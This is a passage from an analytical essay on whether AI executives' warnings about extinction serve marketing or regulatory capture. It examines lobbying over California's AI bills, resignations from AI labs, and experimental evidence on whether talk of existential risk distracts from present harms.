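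Anthropic asked for amendments and got some of them. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added that "we are not certain of this", according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Musk, who by then owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill, Fortune (2024) reported. Hinton and a group of employees at leading AI companies also supported it, in a letter described in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

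This episode counts against Ng's theory, because three of the largest developers fought the kind of strict rules that, in his theory, they were spreading fear to get. It fits the marketing theory much better. Altman had signed the Statement, and 15 months later his company opposed a law intended to reduce the danger. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. But in May 2025, two years after asking Congress to regulate AI, Altman joined other executives in pressing the Senate for minimal regulation, according to Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025).

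California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a milder law that mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A California State Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among the supporters and several technology trade groups among the opponents. Sources disagree about OpenAI's position. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records no public stance, while a LessWrong post, *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), says that OpenAI opposed the bill. The post's author also has the impression that AI companies are more hostile to regulation in private than in public. If that is right, the companies want less regulation than their public warnings suggest.

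The companies also fund different sides in politics, which makes it hard to describe "the industry" as having a single plan. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were early backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict state rules. The fund had $31 million left in mid-2026, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Anthropic has funded a rival group that campaigns for safeguards.

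The capture theory looks stronger in 2026. By July the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all proposed some form of regulation. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) points out that their companies already had the lawyers and security teams to handle a complicated certification process, while start-ups would struggle. Later that month Amodei asked for mandatory testing and for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Those controls would hold back Chinese competitors. But Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed a letter, organised by the chipmaker Nvidia, in favour of open-weight models, which Ng had accused big companies of trying to suppress.

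In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, although in 2025 Anthropic had opposed federal attempts to do that. The company said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A firm that wanted to burden its rivals with regulation would have drafted something harsher. The bill looks more like an attempt to get rules that Anthropic could easily accept.

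Six weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for much more, including mandatory risk assessments, outside audits, limits on using AI to build its successors, and government power to block dangerous training. Sacks replied that these were fixed costs, which big companies could absorb and makers of small custom models could not. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.2% of revenue at a company earning $10 billion and 40% at one earning $50 million. But a law with a threshold like SB 1047's would cost the smaller company nothing. Amodei's outline is for "frontier" legislation, meaning rules for the most advanced models, so the strength of Sacks's objection depends on where Congress would set the threshold. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates worry about small models too, which could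 put pressure on Congress to set it lower.

Sacks had suggested another test in September, when he told the companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The companies have slowed down a little. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei says that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Unlike an essay, a delay costs a company money, but six weeks is short and outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the reason.

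Someone can also be both sincere and self-interested. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei means what he writes, but argues that all of his September proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make other companies adopt practices it already follows. Karpf's sharpest criticism is that the independent evaluators Amodei wants to place inside AI companies will eventually apply for engineering jobs there if they earn far less than the engineers. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that depended on Enron for fees and failed to expose fraud there. Amodei's November essay partly answers the objection by asking Congress to make the scheme compulsory, but someone would still have to pay the evaluators well.

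Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why. Safety is therefore part of how Anthropic competes for staff. This supports a modest version of the claim that the warnings are marketing, although a reputation for being careful is different from a reputation for making something that could kill everyone.

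### People with less to sell

Many of the people who warn about AI do not run AI companies. Hawking, Russell and Bostrom did so years before AI companies had chatbots to sell. Bengio and Hinton supported SB 1047 while the companies it would have regulated lobbied against it. In Field's survey, industry researchers were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were marketing, although the industry average is probably based on only 14 people. Academics and campaigners also have interests, such as grants, book sales and attention, but these don't depend on how much a company like Anthropic is worth.

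Hinton left Google in May 2023. Swoboda and colleagues say that he mainly wanted to be free to criticise the company. Hinton himself said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly. Either way, he gave up a senior job to say things Google had not asked him to say.

People who left more recently have been harsher. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. Coxon and Robinson complained that the companies were not taking the danger seriously enough, and neither said that the companies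 had exaggerated it.

Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026) reports that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. Amodei published his first call for a slowdown four days later, which gives the idea some appeal, but he could equally have been responding to the alarm that the resignation caused. It would also be strange for a company to arrange a public accusation of irresponsibility shortly before it sells shares. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called racing ahead at all costs "absurd" two days before Coxon spoke.

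The motives of people who still work at the companies are harder to judge. In July 2026, 1,134 of them asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that critics read every such letter as an attempt by established companies to "raise the drawbridge behind them", and calls this "a charge, not a proven motive". Many of the signers presumably own shares in their employers. A slowdown could lower the value of those shares by delaying new products or raise it by holding back competitors, so the signers' finances don't reveal much about their sincerity. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful unreleased models are no longer safe to release. This is more informative,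 because we would expect staff to be less worried in private if the warnings were meant only for customers.

The Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 Statement that Amodei signed, released a new statement on 18 November 2026 calling his company, Anthropic, "not a safe AI company" because it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to pause on its own if necessary. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October, and an organisation that existed to promote AI companies would be unlikely to publish such a statement weeks before a share sale.

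But the same statement supports the charge of hypocrisy, and its signers agree on little else. They include Tegmark, who has warned about AI since 2014; Pinker, who has mocked such warnings for almost as long; and some people who want AI to advance faster. Karpf had made a similar charge in September, writing that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

The warnings have had mixed results as publicity. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that politicians were coming to see the industry's leaders as a "monumental political liability".

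### Motive and truth

If a man who sells burglar alarms tells you there have been break-ins on your street, his interest in selling them is a good reason to check with the police before you buy one, but it isn't evidence that the street is safe.

A warning should change someone's mind to the extent that it is more likely when the danger is real than when it is not. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company is 90% likely to issue the same warning either way. Hearing it should change nothing. Now suppose an employee has a 3% chance of resigning in protest if the danger is real and a 1% chance if it is not. The resignation should triple a listener's odds, so someone who had thought there was a 10% chance of serious danger (odds of 1 to 9) should now think there is a 25% chance (1 to 3). At most, the marketing charge shows that a company's warning should not change the listener's estimate,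 and that they need other evidence to judge the danger.

Some of that evidence does not depend on trusting the companies. Hugging Face discovered the July break-in before OpenAI admitted its part, and the Australian government confirmed the breach of its Medicare portal. A company's motives matter more when outsiders can't check its claims, as with the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up the company's research. But a company about to sell shares also has a strong reason to call its models safe.

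Price, a philosopher, argues that institutions should ignore attacks on the character of people who warn of a disaster, unless the attacks bear on the credibility of their advice. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986 engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued for hours that the seals might fail in cold weather. A NASA official said he was "appalled", Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded after launch, killing seven people. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, but its engineers estimated it at about 1 in 100.

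Price draws from this the rule "big bang, low bar": the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He accuses *Nature* of ignoring the rule when it dismissed the worry about AI as fearmongering. The rule is sensible, but applying it requires an estimate of the probability, and estimates for AI come largely from the experts whose judgement the critics question. The Thiokol engineers, by contrast, had designed the part that failed and had data on it. Price is also not neutral, since he co-founded a centre at Cambridge that studies existential risk. Still, anyone who dismisses the danger because of who is warning about it would have to show that nearly all the warnings are worthless, including those from people who lost money or a job by giving them.

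Several critics who worry about regulatory capture believe AI is dangerous and want stricter rules. "Regulation should never come from industry," said Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI, in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for thinking AI needed no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write it. These critics want somebody else to draft the law because the companies are self-interested. Sacks, who thinks the alarm "is becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), sees the same self-interest as a reason to distrust new approval rules. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether Sacks was being hypocritical, since he also comes from the moneyed part of Silicon Valley. Perhaps he is, but that doesn't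 make his point about fixed costs wrong.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

People can accept that the warnings are sincere and still think they do damage. On the day the Statement appeared, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) replied that the greatest risks of a technology usually come from the people who control it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told *El País* in 2024 that the focus on existential threats "only takes the focus away" from things that matter now. The harms these critics have in mind include biased decisions, faked pornography, lost privacy and misinformation.

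Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the objection as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI
- it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation
- it lets companies frame the debate around future risks
- it leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

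For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. The success of ChatGPT explains the growth in generative AI investment, which rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion in 2023, more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they tend to be in any debate about their industry, and tobacco and energy executives usually played risks down. As for politicians, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that attention is fixed, since worry about one risk of AI can make people more interested in the others. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but allow that some distraction is possible because work that does a lot to reduce bias,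 such as removing prejudice from training data, may not help prevent loss of control.

Their case is good but rests mostly on examples, and a critic could choose others. Bundling four effects into one premise is also slightly unfair, because a critic who was right about only one of them might still have identified a real distraction. One of their examples weakens their case. They accept that Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 emphasised existential risk, and reply that international meetings naturally deal with global problems. That may justify the agenda, but time spent on existential risk at a two-day summit was still time unavailable for other topics.

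### What alarming headlines do to people's worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms. Its three online experiments, run in 2024, had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and another 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read either no headlines or five, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

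The table compares people who read headlines about existential risk with people who read nothing. A positive number means the headlines raised the rating. "Clear" means the result remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (clear) | +0.25 (clear) |
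| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (clear) | +0.12 (not clear) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (not clear) | +0.07 (not clear) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not clear) |

Reading about the risk of extinction from AI made people slightly more worried about it. It did not reliably make them less worried about anything else, and if anything it made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm too. Every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

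The fall of 0.42 is the only result that fits the distraction theory. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not reappear in the larger third study. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for that study, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely to be typical, though a much smaller one is possible.

Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The word "automatically" is a necessary qualifier, because the experiments measured concern a few minutes after people read five headlines and can't show what years of such coverage would do. Participants also rated each harm separately and could give all of them a ten, whereas foundations, legislatures and editors have limited money, time and space and have to choose. Critics such as Gebru were mostly worried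 about those choices.

### Money, laws and newsrooms

Evidence about those choices is thinner, and none of it comes from experiments. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that AI ethics organisations continued to receive money and that public interest in the subject held steady or grew. Ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest in November 2023, the same week as the British summit, and a similar coalition promised $500 million over five years in October 2025. Funding for work on present harms therefore continued after extinction became a mainstream topic, though nobody knows whether there would otherwise have been more of it.

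Legislation doesn't show a consistent pattern of distraction either. Newsom's choices in 2024 favoured present harms. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which is mainly about catastrophic risks, and vetoed a bill to restrict children's use of chatbots, which looks like the distraction that critics predicted. But that same month he also signed a law on companion chatbots that included protections for children. Talk of extinction has done little to capture Congress's agenda. In 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, but by July 2026 it had not passed a comprehensive AI safety law, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

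The clearest example supporting the critics comes from Britain, where a public body with limited staff put some present harms aside in favour of graver ones. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so that it could concentrate on the most serious risks. However, the government counted crimes such as fraud and child abuse among those risks. These are also present harms, so fear of extinction was at most part of the reason.

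Distraction is hardest to judge in newsrooms. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines that linked alarmist coverage of AI with existential themes. Counting such headlines shows how common they are, but not what editors would have printed instead. A story about extinction may have replaced one about biased hiring software, or one unrelated to AI.

There is also some evidence that talk of extinction does not hold attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public action. Concern rose more when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. Two of the organisations behind the study work on influencing public opinion, so they have a professional interest in the result, but it agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding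 that people worry more about immediate harms. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk more about those harms to build support for governing AI. If campaigners who fear extinction take this advice, they will draw more attention to present harms.
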